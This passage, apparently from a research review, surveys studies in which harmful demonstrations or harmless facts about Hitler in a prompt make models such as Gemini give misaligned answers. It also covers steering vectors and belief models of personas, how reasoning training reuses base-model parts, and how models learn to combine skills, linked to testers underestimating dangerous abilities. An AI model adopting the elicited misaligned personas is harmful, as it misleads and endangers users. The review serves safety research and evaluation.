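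Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions after each prompt. Another model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned. With financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The rate was higher after demonstrations for all ten sets in both subjects, and human raters who did not know which prompt had produced an answer found gaps of similar size. The gap hardly shrank when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people.

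Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues varied the presentation step by step, using one set of financial answers.

| How the prompt presented the eight answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by the assistant | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
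| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect by itself, but an instruction to continue the pattern led to misaligned answers even when the bad advice was presented in documents. When the researchers kept the instruction but replaced the bad advice with good advice of the same length, none of the answers were misaligned.

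A prompt that only described a misaligned character, without any sample answers, also produced misalignment, at rates of 68.8% in the financial version and 42.2% in the sports version. This fits the idea that the examples select a character the model can already play.

### Which parts of the model respond

The model reads the same harmful advice in both versions of the prompt, so its features for reckless advice are probably active in both. If so, activating them is not enough to cause misaligned behavior, and the demonstrations must also connect them to the model's own answers. The model's existing abilities to continue a text in the manner of its writer and to follow instructions could provide this connection. Vetter and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning, where web documents about villains caused little misalignment until another model rewrote them as an assistant's answers.

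It is unclear which ability matters more. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following predicts much of their result, because a model that follows the pattern it is given behaves harmfully only when the pattern is harmful. This explanation best fits the prompts that explicitly ask the model to continue the pattern. In the plain demonstrations, the model has to infer that request from the format.

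The source of the text also matters, though only in some models. Liu and colleagues placed harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a software tool's output, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned answers about half the time in both cases. Grok 4.1 did so 35.2% of the time when harmful financial advice appeared in the assistant's turns, but only 1.0% of the time when the same advice came from a tool. In Gemini, a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero, with the user's message unchanged.

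These are all measurements of behavior. To look inside a model, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-20B, which has public weights, and computed a direction from average activations:

(harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (safe, continue − safe, neutral).

The subtraction removes any effect the instruction to continue has regardless of content. Activations again differed along this direction in the expected way on new questions, and on sports advice when the direction had been computed from financial advice. But steering with the direction failed. Subtracting it from the activations lowered misalignment from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, which is within the 6% to 22% range that random directions gave. Adding it did not raise misalignment. The direction tracks the condition that produces misalignment but apparently doesn't control the behavior, so the features that do control it remain unidentified.

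### Models that resist

Many models showed no gap between demonstrations and documents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, which gave no misaligned answers in either format. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations and never after documents. In Kimi K2.5, the gap was about six percentage points for demonstrations of false beliefs and close to zero for financial advice.

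The zeros come from a small screening test with 32 answers per condition. A model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would have about a one in five chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 tries (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). An effect as large as Gemini's is therefore very unlikely in these models, but there could be a smaller one that the test missed.

Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap either, even with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. This is hard to reconcile with the effect Afonin and colleagues found in the Qwen family, unless that effect depends on the model version or prompt. In Gemini, misalignment unexpectedly fell from around 40% with two to eight financial examples to 7.8% with 64, because refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this test, so the content of the later examples might explain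 the decline, but an experiment with very long prompts could miss an effect that a short prompt would reveal.

### Harmless facts about a dictator

Harmless examples can also induce misaligned behavior. In a related effect of fine-tuning, called *weird generalization*, training on narrow and often harmless data changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas. For example, a model trained on harmless facts about Hitler's life may adopt his persona, even though no single fact identifies him.

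In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put such facts into the prompt instead. The prompt contained questions about the model's birthplace, habits or favorite music, with answers in the first person. After about six of these examples, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

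Attempts with other data had mixed results. Facts about the murderous version of the Terminator, a film robot, made GPT-4.1 give evil answers about 44% of the time after a single example. Facts about US presidents also worked to some extent. But three other datasets from the fine-tuning research, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had almost no effect with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that in-context learning needs a coherent persona that is common in pretraining text, and a list of dishes doesn't suggest one. If they are right, these failures support the idea that the model reuses features it already has, because the prompt can only bring out a character the model already represents well.

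A reader who tried to reproduce the Hitler result found that, with 15 facts in the prompt, Llama sometimes answered neutrally and remarked that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction through examples is "largely role-play". They think the model often recognizes that the user wants it to play someone and then identifies the person.

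### Prompts and steering as changes to one belief

In the Hitler experiment, the persona appeared suddenly as the number of facts grew. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for such jumps. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as "the speaker is a psychopath". In Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds for a concept is the sum of a starting value and the evidence. They propose that examples add evidence and that a steering vector shifts the starting value:

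log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α).

Here N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and b is the log odds with no examples or steering. The constants a and γ set the size of the two effects, and α makes each additional example add less than the one before.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log odds without steering are −6 + √N. With 16 examples the log odds are −2, a probability of 12%. The probability rises to 50% with 36 examples and 88% with 64. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, 16 examples are enough to reach 50%. A small amount of steering can therefore change the probability a lot when it is near 50%, but hardly at all when it is close to 0% or 100%.

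Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the model with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers by one of five personas, including a psychopath and a narcissist, and steered it with vectors for the same personas. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's average behavior at the other strengths. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted well how many examples the model needed before the persona's answers became more likely than not.

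The good fit shows that the two effects add up in the log odds of the persona's answer, but two separate mechanisms that each raised those log odds would give the same curves without a shared belief inside the model. The test questions also had the same format as the examples and concerned the same trait, so the experiment didn't measure whether misalignment spreads to unrelated subjects. Steering worked only at moderate strengths and in one or a few layers. It had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small model.

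In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) computed a vector for each of three personas in Llama 3.1 8B. They then described the activation after N statements by one persona as a weighted sum of the three vectors, with weights adding up to one. That persona's weight rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This is what we would expect if the model were choosing among personas it already represents. However, they did not intervene on these vectors, so the weights may follow the model's behavior without causing it.

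Their experiments on small transformers trained from scratch also show that in-context learning can do more than select a known task. When the training data was varied enough, the networks could handle tasks they had never seen, using activations nearly at right angles to those for familiar tasks. Removing the directions for familiar tasks hurt performance on those tasks but had little effect on the new ones. Finding an unfamiliar direction in a model's activations during a misaligned answer would not prove that training had added anything, because a fixed network can use different directions for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

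### Whether fine-tuning takes the same route

The results in Gemini and Grok show that susceptible models can become broadly misaligned without any change to their weights. Fine-tuning may still produce misalignment in a different way. A prompt may activate a mechanism the model already has, while fine-tuning creates another one or changes the model more deeply.

Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and examples both add to the same log odds. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then filled its prompt with answers by an ordinary AI assistant. These answers restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. We would expect this if longer training had moved the odds too far for the examples to reverse. But a prompt could also counteract a fine-tuned persona through a different mechanism, so the experiment is weak evidence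 that fine-tuning and examples add to the same log odds.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used linear probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. When prompts or examples made Llama 3.3 70B play a historical figure such as Darwin, it asserted outdated beliefs, but the probes showed little change in which statements it represented as true. By contrast, in a version with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning, the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. That version also stood by false claims 56% of the time when challenged.

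Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the difference. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure, its belief in the figure's false claims rose by only 0.05, and it defended them 14% of the time. The contrast may depend on what the model learns as well as on whether its weights change. The comparison also mixes subjects, since playing Darwin involves no malice, and the study did not test a model misaligned by harmful examples in its prompt.

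A more direct comparison would use one open model that becomes misaligned both ways. Researchers could apply the truth probe in each case and then, while the model reads the harmful examples, remove the persona subspace that Nadaf identified. If this prevented misalignment in both cases, and removing other heavily used directions did not, the two routes would probably share a mechanism.

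## Reasoning models rebuilt from base-model parts

Training a model to reason adds much more to what it can do than emergent misalignment, which mainly changes how it behaves. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, from 61% to 96%. If any update needs new internal parts, one that produces a gain this large seems a likely candidate.

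Developers usually turn a base model into a reasoning model either by using reinforcement learning to reward its successful attempts at problems, or by *distillation*, which trains it to imitate solutions written by a stronger teacher model.

### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the performance of reasoning models from their base models and a few steering vectors. They proceeded in four steps:

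1. They collected about 430,000 sentences that reasoning models wrote while answering general-knowledge and science questions, and averaged the activations over each sentence.
2. For each model, they trained a very small SAE on these averages. The versions they used had 5 to 15 latents, with at most three active at a time. Each latent became a category, which another model named from example sentences. "Problem decomposition" and "answer declarations" are typical names.
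3. They ran a reasoning model's solutions through its base model and found the tokens where the base model would have chosen a different next token. At those tokens, they trained one steering vector per category to make the base model choose what the reasoning model had written. A small network learned how strongly to apply each vector.
4. To solve new problems, they ran both models side by side. Where the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid used it. Where they disagreed, the SAE read the category from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model chose the token with that category's vector added.

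The small dictionary avoids much of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in large ones. SAEs of this size trained with different seeds shared 93% of their latents.

The measure of success is

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy).

On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1% of problems, its reinforcement-trained version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or about 60%. A negative recovery means the hybrid did worse than the base model.

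| Reasoning model | Training | School problems (GSM8K) | MATH500 | Further competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | reinforcement | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | reinforcement | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | reinforcement | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | reinforcement | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 1.5B | distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
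| R1-Distill Llama 8B | distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues give averages of about 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average 8.5%. The fairest comparison is between the 32B models, which share a base model and reach nearly the same accuracy on MATH500. The hybrid for the reinforcement-trained model gained 20.7 percentage points, and the hybrid for the distilled model gained 5.4.

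### What the 76% supports

If reinforcement learning had built a new mechanism for checking a result, no vector could switch it on in the base model, because the mechanism wouldn't be there. High recovery therefore suggests that the base model could already perform the steps and that training mainly taught it when to use them, which would be rerouting and composition.

In one example, the 32B hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried specific values and found the correct answer, 17. The base model alone got the problem wrong. The hybrid steered about 12% of the tokens.

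Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-trained pairs show that the content of the vectors matters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

However, the reasoning model does more than set the schedule for interventions. It processes the solution as the hybrid writes it, and its disagreement with the base model triggers each intervention. If the base model is about to write a wrong number, that disagreement marks the error. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from the reasoning model detecting mistakes.

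The timing signal could also be a new feature, even if the base model already had the steps it triggers. To find out, researchers could test whether a probe on the base model's activations predicts when each step is needed.

### What else could explain the 11%

A distilled model imitates a teacher whose methods may be unlike anything the distilled model's own base model does. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, which vectors can't trigger in the base model. They suggest that recovery is better at 14B and 32B because larger base models already have more of the teacher's methods.

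The low figure is weaker evidence than the high one, because it shows only that this way of rebuilding the model failed. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of training the vectors may explain the failure. Each category has a single direction at a single layer, so the method would miss an old mechanism that needs signals at several layers. The vectors also have to reproduce the teacher's wording, which is probably harder when the teacher is another model.

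The categories may also be a poor fit, and dividing the sentences differently might have recovered more. For the 14B distilled model on MATH500, 82% of the steering went to restating the problem, 17% to remarks about the model's own thinking and under 1% to computation.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what distillation changes. They replaced every MLP in a distilled 7B Qwen model with its base-model counterpart and trained a sparse network alongside it to supply the difference. A model classified about 9% of this network's features as related to reasoning behavior, 37% as responding to technical content, and 48% as resembling ordinary language features.

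They traced the model's habit of hesitating, as when it writes "Wait", to about 2.5% of the features and found that the habit depends largely on computation in the base model. Removing these features from the rebuilt model more than halved the length of its answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. At least some of what distillation teaches is therefore a habit that relies largely on computation already in the base model and contributes little to accuracy.

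These results don't rule out new features. Hu and colleagues note that their method shows where the computation changed, but not whether the representation is new or an old one that has rotated. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reports that a crosscoder found features that raise or lower the probability of "wait", including many specific to a reasoning model. Like the chat-specific latents, these could be new features or old ones that fire in new contexts.

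### An old feature with a new effect

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies *backtracking*, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers had the distilled Llama 8B model write solutions, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran both the base model and the distilled model on these solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations at layer 10 over a few tokens roughly 8 to 13 positions before each backtrack, and subtracted a general average.

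Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector worked about as well as the one computed from the distilled model. Neither vector caused backtracking in the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Because both models processed the same text, the similarity suggests that the feature existed before distillation. Training changed the feature's effect on later layers. This change would appear in a circuit diagram as a new edge from an existing node, but it would not appear in a list of features.

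The experiment does not identify what the layer-10 feature connects to. If the base model already represents "change course now" and distillation connected the feature to that representation, the change is rerouting. If distillation created the representation, an old feature has become the input to a new one. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered nothing for the same two models. Both results would make sense if the distilled model uses a new mechanism to respond to an old signal.

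The layer-10 direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active through much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Random noise also increased the use of "wait", though less than the vector did. Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models and call their result an existence proof.

### Training nothing but vectors

The hybrid needs a reasoning model to determine when to steer. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did without one in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They kept all the original weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, which stayed the same for every problem and every token. A constant vector contains no information about when to take each step, so that timing had to come from the original weights.

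Across four models and two sets of problems, accuracy with the vectors ranged from about 7 percentage points below full training to 8 above it. The follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), used harder benchmarks. On six of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% before training, 42.9% with the vectors and 43.8% with full training.

The 2025 paper treats this as direct evidence of reuse because it assumes that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. That assumption is doubtful for any optimized vector, as in Dunefsky and Cohan's experiment, although the original weights still have to produce the solution.

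Much of the gain in the 2025 experiments was probably in presenting the answer rather than in reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K with vectors, but Sinii and colleagues gave credit only for answers in a required format. Venhoff and colleagues measured 51.9% for the same untrained model, using a different prompt and a different way of choosing tokens and grading answers.

The follow-up found a similar effect. A vector trained only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Training therefore partly reused an ability that anyone could elicit with the right prompt, so the measured gap overstates how much training improved the model.

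Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, to change the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%, and imitation needed an update 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

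Twenty-six bytes can store about 26 letters of English, too few to describe a method for solving word problems, so the methods must have been in the original weights. The difference between the two kinds of training also agrees with the results of Venhoff and colleagues, although Morris and colleagues measured it differently.

They explain this by how much information each kind of training supplies. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per attempt, so four attempts at a problem give at most four bits. A worked solution contains far more information, much of it about wording, and a model trained to imitate it has to learn all of it, with no signal for which parts matter. Still, as with the models rewarded for wrong answers, many rewards together could produce something new.

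Qwen may also be unusually easy to train on these problems. It needed smaller updates than Llama at every scale, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining.

### Reasoning as movement between states

So far, the evidence concerns single steps and directions. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, a July 2026 study, looked at whole solutions. The researchers took the activation at the end of each sentence, compressed it into a short vector z, and assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states. In state s, the vector for the next sentence is

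z(next) = A_s z + b_s + noise,

where A_s and b_s are a matrix and a vector fitted for that state. A table of probabilities describes how the model moves from one state to another. The states correspond partly to stages of reasoning. In the distilled Qwen 1.5B model, for example, one state covers 78% of the sentences that express uncertainty and 68% of those that check earlier work.

Harrasse and colleagues found that moves between states were further from random in the reasoning model in all four pairs of models they studied. On a scale where 0 means every move is equally likely, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in Qwen 1.5B and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the 32B pair. The number of states in use and the time spent in each changed less consistently. They conclude that reasoning training reorganizes the model's internal dynamics globally. Such a change could occur without any new feature, because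 the same states can follow each other in a different order.

But each model wrote its own solutions, so some of the difference may come from the text rather than from how the models work internally. Running the same solutions through both models, as Ward and colleagues did, would separate these two causes.

Harrasse and colleagues also tested the equations fitted on each model on the other. Equations from the base model lost 25.1% of their predictive fit on the reasoning model, while equations from the reasoning model lost 17.4% on the base model. The researchers infer that training refined a structure that was already there. The same asymmetry would appear if training had kept the old states and added new ones, so it supports reuse without ruling out new parts.

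As a causal test, the researchers steered two base models toward the state that the reasoning model would most likely enter next. They used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, Qwen 1.5B solved 60% of the GSM8K problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama 8B solved 46%.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit because the baseline is zero by construction. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If it does, it still has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight more attempts without help. Eight new attempts without steering would be a better baseline.

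### Behavior that moves with the cache

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, October 2026) examines at what point in processing a fine-tuned behavior arises. For every token it has read, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values in a *KV cache*, which attention uses when the model writes later tokens. Loos and Eberle let a fine-tuned model read a prompt, then copied its cache into the original model, which wrote the answer. They also copied caches in the opposite direction.

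They did this with 12 tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Conventions, such as always answering in German, mostly transferred to the original model with the cache. In both Qwen models, a habit of reasoning step by step even when the prompt asked for only the final number transferred too. Emergent misalignment also transferred. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout.

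The original model mostly did not gain new abilities from the fine-tuned model's cache. It did not learn to extract records into a fixed format or to parse sentences, and it only partly learned to convert Georgian and Hungarian spelling into pronunciation. For the behaviors that did transfer, the most important tokens were often parts of the system prompt and chat template, which are identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes something like a steering vector into these positions, which activates behavior the original model can already produce.

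This result is a reason not to extend the conclusion about reasoning to all abilities. For narrow skills that the original model lacked or performed badly, the fine-tuned weights had to contribute to generating the answer. Those weights may still combine old features in new ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the skills needed new features.

The division also depends on the training method. Most experiments used LoRA with a low learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the cache from the prompt produced at most 1% misalignment in the original model, compared with 5% to 8% in the fine-tuned models. A cache can also carry ability if someone optimizes it for that purpose, and Loos and Eberle cite work in which trained cache entries matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

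### From mathematics to dangerous abilities

The reasoning experiments use harmless problems, mostly in mathematics, and Venhoff and colleagues say that their categories are biased toward mathematics. The same kind of reuse could produce a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, only if the base model already had the necessary knowledge and could perform the individual steps. A short list of vectors can change when a model uses a fact, but it can add few facts that the model never learned. Base models probably meet this condition unusually well in mathematics, because pretraining data contains so many worked problems.

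Reinforcement learning also works only if the base model occasionally completes the task, or at least a part of it that earns a reward, and someone can check the result. Checking is easy for a mathematics answer or for whether a program breaks into a test server, but much harder for a long plan in the physical world. Distillation doesn't have this requirement, since the teacher supplies the successful examples, but the evidence of reuse is also weakest for this method.

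Finally, the steps must still work in much longer tasks. Harrasse and colleagues make no claim about tool use, long-term planning or agents, and a cyberattack may involve all three. An attack may also require combinations of skills that the base model never produces, and triggering one familiar step at a time does not test whether a model can combine skills in new ways.

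## Combining separate skills, and what happens when one is missing

Suppose a trusted model can find a flaw in a program and can also write code that exploits a flaw someone describes to it, but has never done one after the other. Testers who ask only for complete attacks would see it fail and might approve it. If it is easy enough for a model to learn to combine the skills it has, a later update could make this one dangerous without teaching it another skill.

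### Rare abilities and absent ones

A model that fails once may succeed on the hundredth attempt. Researchers therefore measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include a success 92% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. The results were similar in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters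 solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 if it makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose the base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

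With so many attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass all its tests.

They conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly amplifies solutions the base model could already produce. If that is always true, testers could find any ability that such training would bring out by sampling the trusted model enough times. However, a distilled model clearly outperformed its base model even with many attempts, which is consistent with the difficulty of rebuilding distilled models from base-model vectors.

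However, these base models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, so they could do well in training without learning much else. A fairer test would use a task the model can't yet do.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed such a task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned the functions one at a time. It wrote solutions using prompts that included the definitions. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function did.

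In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)) and rewarded only correct final answers. They then tested the model on functions left out of this stage. It solved 64% of the new pairs, and its accuracy rose from about 5% to 27% on chains of three functions and from about 1% to 15% on chains of four.

Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on the longer chains near zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs barely helped either, and accuracy on chains of three reached at most 2.6%. The gain therefore depended on both practice at combining functions and the training method.

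The results for repeated attempts also differed from what Yue and colleagues found. The trained model's advantage shrank with more attempts on single functions and pairs, as they would predict, but on chains of five it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill.

A less striking explanation is that reinforcement learning may partly have restored a habit the model lost in the first stage of training. That stage used about 116,000 solutions that each applied a single function, which may have taught the model to stop after one. Before the second stage, more than half of its errors on chains of three came from ignoring the nesting, and afterwards none did. Llama can presumably follow nested functions in ordinary code. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions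 in the prompt, would show how much of the skill it had at the start.

Whatever its origin, the skill transferred to another task. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string functions alone, including pairs of them, it solved 35%. The effect was much smaller on harder problems with four numbers, where it solved about 6%. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely. Training on harmless puzzles might therefore help a model combine skills in a more dangerous subject, and nobody would suspect this from reading the training data.

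### When a part is missing

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied how models combine two skills: recalling facts from training and using facts in the prompt. They invented thousands of biographies so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. In one question, the model has to name the occupation of the business partner of a publication's chief editor, using some facts from the prompt and recalling the others.

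After Qwen2.5 1.5B had learned both skills separately, reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled its accuracy. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalize well after the same training. A model trained from the start to imitate answers to combined questions scored 90% on familiar patterns but 18% on questions with kinds of relationship absent from its training questions, and reinforcement learning barely improved it.

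For the model with both skills, the benefit of reinforcement learning persisted even with 512 attempts per question. Cheng and colleagues infer that the combined ability was absent before this training. But the model already answered 24% of the hardest kind of question in a single attempt, so the ability wasn't wholly absent. Even 512 attempts can miss a rare solution, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will fail all 512 about 95% of the time.

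Reinforcement learning seems much worse at supplying a missing method than at teaching a model when to use methods it already knows. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. Some puzzles gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easier to find by working backward. On these puzzles, the model that knew only the forward method scored 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. The model that knew both methods rose from 27.1% to 94.1%, largely because it learned which method suited which puzzle. This resembles rerouting existing features, but the researchers classified the written solutions and did not examine features.

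Their result on composition conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. One model could solve single puzzles but had never seen a chain in which the answer to one puzzle feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five puzzles did not improve its performance. When the earlier fine-tuning included chains of two, the same reinforcement learning produced large gains.

The two results may differ because the models succeeded at different rates during training. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the successful ones more probable, so the model learns nothing if they all fail. Yuan and colleagues' model made 16 attempts per problem. At least one of 16 attempts succeeds 97% of the time if the success rate is 20%, but less than 0.1% of the time if it is one in 20,000. Their model could already solve some pairs and practiced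 on those, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with longer chains.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. When supervised training on compositions came first, it raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

More practice on separate skills is a poor substitute for practice on combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that became good at two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually still failed at problems that needed both. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) left one skill out of reinforcement learning and then tried to repair the gap. Training on problems that combined the missing skill with others repaired it, but training on the skill alone did not.

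### Amplification, composition and acquisition

According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, researchers disagree about reinforcement learning partly because their models start from different states. Qu measures a model's state on a task by how often it produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts, and by how reliably it performs each step when given the correct input and told to do that step. For the second measure, Qu uses the success rate of the weakest step, since one missing step can block the whole solution.

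| Starting state | Complete solutions | Separate steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | available with enough attempts | reliable | mathematics problems used by Yue and colleagues |
| Composition-limited | very rare or absent | reliable | long chains of functions used by Yuan and colleagues |
| Acquisition-limited | very rare or absent | at least one missing | models that Cheng and colleagues taught only one skill |

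Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 72915 gives 29157 and then 59157. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Three small models received different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's single-attempt accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

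| Supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

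After separate training on F and G, all three models performed both operations almost perfectly but never combined them correctly in testing. In the two Qwen models, reinforcement learning had no effect until they had seen some worked examples of composition, though a hundred were enough for it to start working.

Gemma is the exception. It had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 47.6%. Qu found the likely reason in the training records, which show that before reinforcement learning Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That may mean as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, and at that rate there is about a 64% chance that all 9,600 test attempts would fail. Testers who took those failures as proof that Gemma couldn't solve the problems would have underestimated what a short round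 of further training could do.

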